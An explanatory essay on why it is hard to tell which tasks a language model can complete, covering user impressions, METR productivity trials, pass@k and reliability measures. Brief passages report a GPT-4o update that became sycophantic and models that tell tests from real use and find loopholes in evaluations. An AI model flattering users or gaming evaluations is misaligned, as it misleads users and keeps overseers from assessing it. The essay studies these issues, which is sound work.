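# Why it is hard to find the boundary between tasks a language model can and cannot complete

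## What a capability boundary is, and a case in which an expert could not find it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are families of these models. A developer trains a model on an enormous collection of writing and code, then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. One model can translate a letter, repair a program and answer a chemistry question, but no specification lists which jobs it will do well, so people find out by trying.

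In the everyday sense, a model's capability boundary is the line between the tasks it can and cannot complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes current abilities as "jagged" because the same systems do very well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. So a tester cannot find the boundary simply by raising the difficulty until the model starts to fail.

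### The basic terms

On its own, a model only returns text. For longer work, it runs inside software that gives it instructions, shows it files, runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results. This software is called a harness (many engineers say scaffold), and a model working inside a harness is an agent. Claude Code, which Anthropic introduced in February 2025, is a harness for programming. The user describes a change, and the model reads the project, edits the files and runs the tests. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers that Anthropic published in January 2026, points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. When an agent fails, the cause may be the model or the harness.

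The same guide defines a task as a single problem with stated inputs and a stated criterion of success, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as whatever judges the attempt. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with graders. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, an agent changes code to fix a real problem reported in a public Python project, and the project's tests check the result. Developers release new models every few months and usually announce each generation with a table of benchmark scores.

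### From a line to a probability

*Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls the capability boundary "rarely formalized" and defines it operationally as the observed separation, under a fixed evaluation setup, between the questions a model eventually solves and those it does not. The researchers gave competition mathematics questions to four fairly small reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. They then examined each model's internal state at the last word of the question, before any working had begun. A simple linear classifier could predict from that state, with about 97 to 99% accuracy, whether the model would solve the question. Among the questions a model solved, those close to the dividing line took 1.5 to 2 times as much text to work through as those farther from it.

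For questions like these, the boundary is sharp enough to be detected inside the model, though Zhang and colleagues warn that the signal may partly reflect how hard a question is for any model. Their definition also sorts every question into solved or unsolved, which suits a contest problem with one right answer better than a long agent task, because an agent's results vary from run to run. The Anthropic guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. The agent may pass either task on one run and fail it on the next, and the definition doesn't settle whether the 50% task counts as solved.

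The question can be answered only once someone chooses a required chance of success, q. Let p(t, m, c) be the chance that model m completes task t under conditions c, which cover the wording of the request, the harness, the tools, the time and the computing budget. A task is within the model's reach if p(t, m, c) is at least q and out of reach if it is lower. The capability boundary of m is the line between these two sets of tasks. In the example, both tasks are within the agent's reach when q is 40%, only one is at 80%, and neither is at 95%, although the model is the same in each case. A better harness can also bring a task within reach without any change to the model, and a badly worded request can put one out of reach. The sensible choice of q depends on the use, and a payroll system, for example, needs one well above 50%.

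This makes "the model can do it" a claim with several hidden parts, and an experienced user can get into trouble with it.

### Two days with Claude Opus 4.5

Simon Willison is a programmer who maintains Datasette and sqlite-utils, two open-source tools for working with data. He also writes a blog about language models, which had 79 posts in November 2025, and he tries nearly every important model within days of its release. He should have been as able as anyone to say what a new model can do that the old one could not.

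In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) describes using a preview of the model in Claude Code for real work on sqlite-utils, the weekend before Anthropic released it on 24 November 2025. Opus 4.5 did most of the work in 20 commits (saved sets of changes) across 39 files, adding 2,022 lines and deleting 1,173. The preview ended at eight o'clock on Sunday evening, with a few issues still open. Willison went back to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's cheaper model from two months earlier, and kept working at the same pace.

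He thought Opus 4.5 was clearly excellent and did not deny that it was an improvement, but he could not say with confidence that anything he had given it had shown a meaningful difference. Benchmarks did not help him, because the leading models' scores differed by single percentage points and he could not translate a point into anything he needed to do that day. Google's Nano Banana Pro, an image model from the same month, could draw usable infographics, and earlier image models had been very bad at that. He had no such example for the leading language models. He used to keep a collection of tasks just beyond what they could do, but the models had solved them one by one and he had not replaced them. So he asked the laboratories to accompany each new release with prompts that failed on the previous model and succeed on the new one.

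Six weeks later, on 4 January 2026, Willison (2026) wrote instead that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, where small improvements move a model across an "invisible capability line" and it can solve much harder coding problems. In May, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), he said that coding agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work", and that this had taken a little while to become clear. In September, in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), he still called the November models incremental improvements, but said they had crossed a line into being reliable enough for daily use.

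The fullest retelling came on the first anniversary of the release. Opus 4.5, wrote Willison (2026) in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, was the first model he had used with Claude Code whose default result was generally the right thing. He also quoted Anthropic's launch announcement, in which testers said that tasks "near-impossible for Sonnet 4.5" were now within reach, and added that this had held up. (In the same post he was unsure whether the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, was another such point.)

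The same person at first could not name any difference in the release, and later judged it a turning point. Both reports seem sincere. How could they both be right?

### What may have happened

Perhaps the two days were too short, or the work was too easy. Willison's (2025) release notes, *sqlite-utils 4.0a1 has several (minor) backwards incompatible changes*, give some idea of the work. One change replaced the column type FLOAT with REAL. Another altered the quotation marks around table names, after which Claude Code had the "mind-numbing" job of updating hundreds of tests. Elsewhere he mentions large-scale refactorings, so the work was not trivial. But he chose it because the project needed it, and both models may have been able to do it easily. Suppose, for illustration, that Sonnet 4.5 got jobs of this kind right 95 times in 100 and Opus 4.5 got them right 98 times. Over 20 jobs, the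 expected number of failures would be 1 for Sonnet and 0.4 for Opus, a difference too small to notice in a weekend.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in a way that a weekend of short jobs would probably not reveal. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job fills it. An engineer at Anthropic who was building harnesses for jobs of several hours found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it took to be the limit. Summarising the earlier conversation did not fix this, so the harness had to clear the window and start a fresh agent with handover notes. With Opus 4.5 the behaviour largely went away, and the engineer dropped the resets. Willison's experience is consistent with this. In December he tried much longer jobs, and his newsletter for that month called Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a "next-level upgrade" for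 them. In one of these jobs, Claude Code wrote a JavaScript interpreter in Python over 15 hours of intermittent prompting, with 37 prompts and 2,417 tool calls. But he reports no attempt at the same job by Sonnet 4.5, so we can't tell how the older model would have done.

The new model may also have been more reliable rather than capable of new kinds of task. Willison mostly describes the change this way, saying that he made fewer corrections and got the right result by default. Suppose the old model gets seven in ten of a typical day's jobs right and the new one gets nine in ten. The user then has to correct one job in ten instead of three, a difference they would notice throughout the day. Yet the old model would probably complete any one of those jobs if given two or three attempts. The improvement would be real, but there would be no clean example of what Willison asked the laboratories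 for, a prompt that fails on Sonnet 4.5 and works on Opus 4.5. His remark about near-impossible tasks doesn't fit this reading well, though the evidence he gives right after it is again about how often he had to step in. Greater reliability might also explain the success on those tasks, since small gains at each step of a long job add up.

Other things besides the model changed between November and January. The Sunday evening switch was the only time he used both models on the same project in the same week, apparently in the same harness, and it showed no difference between them. Even that comparison was not fair, because Sonnet got only the work that was left. After the switch, he changed what he asked for. He noticed that agents do very well when a project comes with a large set of existing tests, and he picked projects that had one. One of his long December jobs, the 4.5-hour translation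 of an HTML parser from Python to JavaScript, used GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness and no Claude model. He also had a holiday. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, credits Opus 4.5 coupled with the Claude Code harness, and adds that the Christmas break gave people who had been too busy a couple of weeks to try the new models. A user with more time, longer jobs and better tests would have found out more about Sonnet 4.5 too.

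Hindsight has certainly distorted some details. In the anniversary post, Willison says he had not been using Claude Code as a daily driver before Opus 4.5 because it did not feel reliable enough. But in October 2025, *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (Willison, 2025) listed Claude Code on Sonnet 4.5 first among his daily drivers. The January note places GPT-5.2 in November, though OpenAI released it on 11 December. Fowler, who quotes that note, gives the same wrong month, a hint that the accounts of the "November inflection" are partly copied from one another.

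But hindsight cannot explain the whole reversal. In the November issue of his newsletter, *LLM digest* (2025), Willison already called Opus 4.5 his new favourite for code and "extraordinarily good" at complex projects. The same issue makes the new model's contribution less clear, because the most ambitious project he had yet completed with heavy use of an agent was a new permissions system for Datasette, and he had hinted at that work in October, before the model was out. Willison (2026) also collected reports from other programmers who noticed a change. Andrej Karpathy says coding agents basically did not work before December and basically have since. Max Woolf, a former sceptic, complains that he cannot say how much better Opus 4.5 is without sounding like a promoter. These are also impressions, from people who were reading one another, and none includes a task that both models attempted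 under the same conditions.

The four explanations are compatible, and firsthand accounts can't show how much each contributed. The change may well have been large, but we can't tell from what Willison and the others wrote which tasks crossed the capability boundary.

### Who needs the boundary, and what a mistake costs

Misjudging the boundary gets expensive when somebody has to decide how closely to check a model's work, though a programmer can often get by with whichever model feels better. The Anthropic engineer asked Opus 4.5, in one sentence, for a program with which users could make simple video games. Working alone, the model produced a game that looked right, but the characters did not respond to the controls. A harness with one agent to plan and another to test the result produced a game that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer found that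 the boundary had "moved outward" and that the testing agent was now a waste of money for many tasks. A developer who misjudges the boundary can ship a broken game by trusting the model too much, or pay for checks on work that was already sound.

A company choosing a model has the same problem. At its release, Opus 4.5 cost two thirds more than Sonnet 4.5 for the same amount of text. A company that buys Opus 4.5 may be paying the extra for nothing if both models can do its jobs, but Sonnet 4.5 is a false economy if only Opus 4.5 can do them. According to the guide from Anthropic, which sells the upgrades, teams without tests of their own face weeks of trying out each stronger model that appears, while teams that have tests can upgrade in days.

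For people who test models for dangerous abilities, underrating a model is a worse mistake than overrating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They had not shown that the models could do this. Unneeded safeguards would have wasted effort and perhaps inconvenienced legitimate users, but wrongly concluding that the models could not help might have made that help available to anyone with an account. The report also notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

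## Why users' impressions of a model's limits are hard to put into words

People usually first notice a model's limits, or a new model's advantage, as an impression they form while using it, which they then describe with a comparison. In *Vibe Check*, a review of Claude Fable 5.1, Parrott and Shipper (2026) recall that they called the first Fable a "warp drive" because it was more powerful than any coding model they had tried before. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, told readers to use the next version for difficult, very complex or long tasks, and expected no appreciable gain over Claude Opus 5.5 for most other purposes. Such descriptions convey how powerful a model is or roughly which tasks suit it, but they don't specify a task that someone else could run or how to tell whether the model did it well.

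### What people test and how they judge

Vibe-testing means judging a model informally, by using it on one's own prompts and tasks. For *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media about this practice. Nearly all were technical people, and 92% used AI daily. Most (82%) said they had vibe-tested models, and 86% said they had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores would suggest. When asked how they judged answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their way of working. The volunteers were too few and too technical to show how common any of this is among ordinary users.

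The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and video reviews. They found that reviewers vary two things. One is what they test: the type of task, its complexity, how much the request leaves unsaid, how tight its constraints are. The other is how they judge the answer, which takes in correctness but also tone, the effort of reading it, and whether the user felt in control. A user who says "this model is better" has usually left both out. Two people who disagree about a model may have given it different work, or may have read the same answer and cared about different things in it. (Itzhak and colleagues accepted only comparisons that described at least one concrete test, so their collection leaves out the vaguest impressions.)

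To see how much this matters, the researchers rewrote 100 small Python exercises from a benchmark, making four versions of each to suit four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. Two models answered each version. If only one model's code passed the exercise's tests, that model won. Otherwise the verdict depended on ratings of qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by what the invented user cared about.

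From the beginner's point of view, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, in only 3% of comparisons on the original exercises but 77% on the personalised versions. When the exercises were reworded without adding anything about the user, it won only 6%, so a change of phrasing alone does not explain the reversal. GPT-5.1 had tended to give little more than the solution, while the smaller model explained its answers like a tutor. A beginner would prefer the explanations, unless the request already made clear that a beginner was asking. In the researchers' check, the stronger models solved about 87% of the exercises under both wordings, so the swing had little to do with whether GPT-5.1 could do them.

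However, all three judges behind these win rates were language models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B themselves. Six graduate students checked 32 comparisons from other pairings. They mostly agreed with the model judges on the original exercises, but only eight comparisons used personalised versions, and agreement on those was low and inconclusive. The experiment shows that the framing of a request can reverse a model judge's preference. This is a good reason to suspect that framing can do the same to people's preferences, but it does not show that it does.

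### Feeling faster and being slower

Users' impressions of a model often include factual claims, such as "this saves me time". Users can be badly wrong about these claims, though not about which answer they liked.

The best evidence is a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers divided the expected time with AI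 allowed by the expected time without it and subtracted one, so a negative figure means AI saved time.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks with AI had taken 19% longer. At those rates, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the developers would remember it taking about 80.

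The measured times came from the hours developers reported for each task, yet the developers then formed an overall belief that contradicted those reports. They could not check this belief directly because no one did the same task both ways, so each had to compare a task with an imagined version of it. The coin toss lets a researcher compare the two ways of working across many tasks, but an individual developer has no equivalent method.

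It is less certain that the developers slowed down than that they misjudged their speed. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, which is close to zero but far from the 20% saving they believed in. METR (2025) therefore considers the gap between belief and measurement better supported than the slowdown, and more likely to hold elsewhere. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and few programmers know their code as well as these did.

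METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems it ran into. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It therefore calls the data an unreliable signal and thinks the estimates probably understate the speedup. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. That is likely, but METR bases this belief on conversations with the participants, the kind of evidence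 that had misled people in the first trial.

Self-reports have meanwhile grown more enthusiastic. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people can save many hours on work that matters little, such as a dashboard nobody much needed. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

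Individuals may also be right about how much faster they work, even when their company gains less. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding tools raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision.

METR has since tried a study design in which every participant uses AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to shorten the running time of a script that trains a model further. Those with Fable 5 reached the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task, but it gives the claim that the new model is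 better a meaning that others can check.

### Why the impression stays vague

Users see only part of the boundary because they choose which tasks to give the model. In METR's second experiment, between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One held back any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. In everyday use, people may also avoid giving the model tasks they expect it to fail, and some of METR's developers did say that they leaned towards AI's strengths when they had agents. Users who work this way rarely see the model near its limit, and they give a new model mostly tasks that the old one could already do. That may be part of why Willison found no difference in his weekend with Opus 4.5.

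The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data from the second experiment, estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. But users who never give a model a task will not find out if their prediction about it was wrong.

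Users probably also adjust their requests without noticing. Someone whose model keeps overlooking a file starts to name the file, and after a few weeks does so out of habit. The model now succeeds partly because of help the user no longer thinks of as help. In the previous section's notation, the conditions c have changed, but nobody has recorded the change. This is plausible but has not been shown. Itzhak and colleagues showed that added information about the user can change which answer a judge prefers, but they did not study whether people add it without noticing.

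When a new model differs from an old one only in being more reliable, arithmetic alone explains why users struggle to describe the difference. In the earlier example, the old model gets seven jobs in ten right and the new one gets nine. Suppose a user tries one such job once on each model.

| Result of one try on each model | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | 63% |
| Only the new model succeeds | 27% |
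| Only the old model succeeds | 7% |
| Both fail | 3% |

Most of the time, the user sees no difference between the old model and the new one. About one time in four, the old model fails a task and the new one completes it, which looks like the perfect example of the difference. But if a reader tries the same task on the old model, it will succeed seven times in ten, and the example will then look wrong. A user who has seen this happen may well say only that the new model feels better, which in this case is true.

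Forgetting a model's failures could explain the gap between the task records and developers' final beliefs in METR's first trial, but so could optimism, or the fact that some developers find the work less tiring with AI. One participant later said that in his ordinary work he used to look at something else while a prompt ran, and keep looking long after it had finished. Time like that may not feel like work. METR did not separate these causes, so forgetting is only one possible explanation.

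There is better evidence that people can recognise good work without being able to list what makes it good. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, and would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The tests are a written definition of success, and they left out things the maintainers wanted.

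Users also fail to recognize how good a model's work is once it is beyond their own ability. Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, compares the user to a weak chess player, who would lose to the engines of the early 1980s and so can't feel how much engines have improved since. Someone who talks to a model cleverer than themselves might likewise feel that progress had stopped. The analogy explains why people's impressions plateau, but it doesn't show that progress can't be measured. A weak player can still read the score when two engines play each other, and a user who could not have written a program can still see it crash.

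### When the impression was right

Impressions can also catch problems that formal tests miss. While OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o in 2025, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update did well in the company's evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version. OpenAI released the update, found that the model had become sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily), and withdrew it. The company wrote that the release had been the wrong call. Willison thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' "vibe checks".

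The testers could not say exactly what was wrong. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and says it is hard to pin down what is off about a model without starting to doubt oneself. Users in the A/B tests also gave their impressions, and they liked the model. The testers, who turned out to be right, had long practice in looking for problems, which users do not need in order to give a quick thumbs-up.

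In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks, correctly, that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in its products. Willison (2026) highlights one of them, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier thinking from a session and made it seem "forgetful and repetitive". That description was accurate, but the model was unchanged and the fault was in the harness, so users who naturally concluded that the model had deteriorated were wrong. The complaints were also hard to combine. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected different users at different times, and that their symptoms varied widely.

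Anthropic's tests had missed an earlier decline too. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A session with five wrong turns can still get full marks on a test that checks only the final answer, even though the user has noticed a real problem. The user's impression is therefore useful evidence that something differs, but much weaker evidence of what differs or why.

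### A complaint from early 2025

Users sometimes report that new models are no better, even when benchmark scores have risen a lot. In early 2025, the founder of a start-up that used models to search software for security holes complained that almost no release since the previous summer had helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been a clear improvement, but its successors helped only slightly, if at all, and OpenAI's new reasoning models didn't help, although benchmark scores kept rising. Other founders reported the same thing. The start-up's results on its own benchmark had hardly improved either, so the complaint was based on more than impressions.

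The founder suspected that developers had trained their models on the test questions, and that benchmarks of short puzzles are a poor measure of long work in a real codebase. The models also kept reporting harmless flaws, even when told to report only dangerous ones. An engineer in the same trade had seen the same pattern but was less sure of the cause. OpenAI's reasoning models seemed to need different prompts, which his team had not yet written.

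Most later reports contradict the founder's complaint. Goedecke recalls that the mood was very negative when GPT-5 came out, but within three months a version of it had become his preferred model for coding agents. A participant in METR's first trial was struck by how much the models had improved between February and July 2025. Willison's inflection point followed that winter. None of these people was running the founder's security scanner, so the complaint may have been accurate about that product, but within a year it looked wrong as a claim about models in general.

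The mismatch persists, however. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of combined benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Turning an impression into a candidate task

A user who wants to get from a feeling to something testable can start from the last time the feeling occurred.

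1. Find that session and copy out the request, the files, the harness and every correction made along the way. The corrections are the easiest part to forget and may be the whole difference.
2. Decide what "better" meant. Did the model finish something that the other one could not, or finish it more often, or write an answer that was nicer to read? The last is a preference, and no capability boundary will show it.
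3. Put an answer that was good enough next to one that was not. Write down what a stranger would have to look for in order to sort them the same way.
4. Fix the request and the starting files, and predict how each model will do before running anything.
5. Add a harder version, preferably one that would normally seem not worth trying.
6. Run every version several times on both models, from the same starting point and without helping.

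Suppose someone who works with property contracts says, "The new model is much better with long documents." After these steps, the sentence might become: "I give the model an 80-page lease with its three amendments and ask once, with no follow-up, which clauses the amendments changed. It lists all eleven changed clauses and no others, and correctly quotes the current wording of each. I expect the new model to do this nearly every time and the old one to miss at least one clause in most attempts." A lawyer has listed the eleven clauses beforehand, so anyone can mark the answers.

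If both models find all eleven clauses every time, the prediction has failed. The user can then try a lease with ten amendments or go back to the second step, since the new model may have felt better for its shorter answer.

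## Stating exactly what it means that a model can do a task

The prediction about the lease is easier to check than "much better with long documents", but two people could still test it and get opposite results. One might paste the lease into a chat window, while the other gives the model a program for comparing documents. One might accept only the first answer, and the other the best of five. They might also disagree about whether "nearly every time" means 90% or 99%.

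To say that a model can do a task, a tester has to fix eight things: the model's version and settings, the harness and tools, the information supplied, the time and computing budget, the number of attempts, the human help allowed, the success criterion, and the reliability threshold. The threshold is q, the required chance of success. A general template looks like this:

> *Model, version and settings* runs in *harness* with *tools*. It receives *request, files and background information*. Each attempt may use up to *amount of time, steps, tokens or money*, with *amount* of human help. The user takes *the first result, or the best of k*. An attempt succeeds if *grader* judges that it meets *criterion*. The model succeeds at least *q* of the time.

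For a coding task, the completed paragraph might read:

> Claude Opus 5.5, at maximum reasoning effort, works in a harness with a command line and a file editor but no internet. It receives a job-queue program as it stood on 4 September 2026 and a 150-word ticket asking that a cancelled job never run again. Each attempt may take up to 1,000 steps, and reaching that limit counts as failure. Nobody answers its questions or corrects its work, and the user takes the first result. An attempt succeeds if hidden tests confirm the new behaviour, the project's own tests still pass, and the model has not edited them. At least 80% of attempts succeed.

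The claim is invented, but its conditions resemble those in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models five times on each of 100 coding tasks that engineers wrote about software they knew. The claim's sentence about the step limit matters because *ExpertCrowd-SWE* handled the limit differently, excluding and rerunning any run that hit the step or output limit. Opus 5.5 had 27 such runs, and counting them as failures would lower its share of fully correct runs only from about 27% to 25%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 55, about one for every nine runs that counted. Because the published scores cover only runs that finished within the limits, they are slightly higher than the rates of success within 1,000 steps would be.

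### At least one success, or success every time

Suppose a model has the same chance p of completing a particular task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells nothing about the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. Two measures follow:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- All-k success, the chance that every one of them succeeds, is p^k. (Many papers write this as pass^k, which is easy to misread.)

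If a model succeeds on each try with probability p = 0.3 and makes k = 10 independent tries, the chance of ten failures is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one success is about 97%. The chance of ten successes is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. Someone who needs one correct result from ten tries would say that the model can do the task, while someone who needs ten correct results in a row would say that it can't, even if they agree on the result of every run.

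| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 35% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 90% |

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the measure. In the tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 of the 100 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus.

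Pass@k suits tasks where results are easy to check and a wrong attempt does no harm. If a model writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, the user can discard the bad ones automatically, and at p = 0.3 needs 3.3 attempts on average to get a correct one. But if the checker accepts every correct result and also one in ten wrong ones, and the user takes the first result it accepts, the chance of ending up with a correct result within ten attempts falls from 97% to about 80%.

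Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026) that a large enough k makes anything look good. A 20-sided die rolls a 20 only 5% of the time, but its pass@100, the chance of at least one 20 in 100 rolls, is 99.4%. Brooker would use pass@k only for simple tasks with reliable checks and no human in the loop. That limit seems right for most products, where a person would have to read the failed attempts, but it is too strict for someone asking whether a model could ever produce a dangerous result, since one success may be enough to cause harm.

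All-k success fits unattended work, such as an agent that issues refunds all day. Anthropic recommends it for customer-facing agents and says that for coding, people usually care about success on the first try, whose probability is p. All-k success is harder to achieve, since a 90% chance of ten correct runs in a row requires each run to succeed about 99% of the time.

### When attempts are not independent

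Both formulas can give very inaccurate results if something affects all the attempts at once. Suppose the model needs an online service that is down on 70% of days, and always succeeds when the service is up. A single attempt on a random day succeeds 30% of the time. But ten attempts on the same day all succeed or all fail, so pass@10 and all-10 success are both 30%.

One attempt can also affect the next. If the first run issues a refund and nobody resets the database, the work is already done when the second run starts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) therefore started every attempt from a fresh copy of the records. If the second run can read the first one's error messages, it may do better, but then the two runs are one longer attempt with feedback.

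The formulas for all-k success and pass@k hold only for a single task, but people often put a benchmark's average into them. Li and colleagues gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If it had that same chance of success on every task, it would be expected to complete about 0.03% of them all 20 times (0.665 to the 20th power), but it actually did so on 47.5%. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, calculating from the average underestimates all-k success and overestimates pass@k.

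The remedy is to calculate each measure task by task and then average. If a task has n runs, c of them successful, a tester can count the groups of k runs that contain at least one success, and the groups that contain nothing else. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives the resulting formulas, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

- estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
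- estimated all-k success = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If three of ten runs succeed, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain at least one success (53%), and 3 contain two (7%). The method needs at least k runs of each task, and many studies have fewer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes papers for often reporting only pass@1, too often from a single run, and for rarely stating the number of runs.

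Repeated failure is also weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding model failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. A model that solves a task one time in ten would still fail eight runs in a row 43% of the time.

### Capability and reliability

Pass@k comes close to what people usually mean by capability, which is whether the model has the task in it at all. Reliability is about whether the model can be trusted to do the task again tomorrow, and all-k success captures only part of that. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts, with twelve measures between them:

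- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs give the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- **Robustness:** whether success survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm follows.

A Princeton project tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require web searches and work with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. Accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved only a little. The project's website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87.

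These ranges don't prove that reliability is standing still, because the two scales work differently. The measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 1 again if it always fails. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on this measure, and one with 71.1% accuracy scored 0.71. A weak agent can thus start with a high score and have little room to rise. (An error in the formula in the preprint gave zero to every task with mixed results, so older figures make agents look less consistent than they were.)

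Recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall. On GAIA, however, they have not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers are wrong, and some of the newest are worse. A user therefore can't find the boundary of a model's abilities by asking it whether it completed a particular task correctly.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a capable enough model would also be reliable, since an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but they point out that today's agents are far from that. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. For example, an agent that always completes the same 60 tasks in 100 has an all-5 success of 60%, and its owner can learn not to assign it the other 40. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has the same average accuracy, but its all-5 success is about 8%, and nobody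 can predict which task it will fail next. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may still be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but it is unfit to run unsupervised.

### One task and a kind of task

So far p has referred to a single task instance, such as a particular lease or ticket. People usually want to know about a kind of task, such as fixing small bugs, but instances that look alike can have very different success rates. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Among the tasks whose known solution changes at most ten lines in a single file, every agent solved 25, and another 12 were solved by none. The best agent found the right file in all 12. In one, it tried to stop a value from changing, whereas the accepted fix let the value change but did not save it.

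Some of the 12 may be faulty tests rather than hard tasks. Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails every one of many trials, the task is more often broken than too hard. Either way, a tester who tried only one of the 12 would conclude that agents cannot fix small bugs, though one of the 25 would have led to the opposite conclusion.

A claim that a model can do a kind of task needs two numbers, the success rate required on each instance and the share of instances that must reach it. "80% success at fixing small bugs" could mean that the model fixes 80% of the bugs on every attempt and never fixes the rest, or that it fixes each bug on 80% of attempts.

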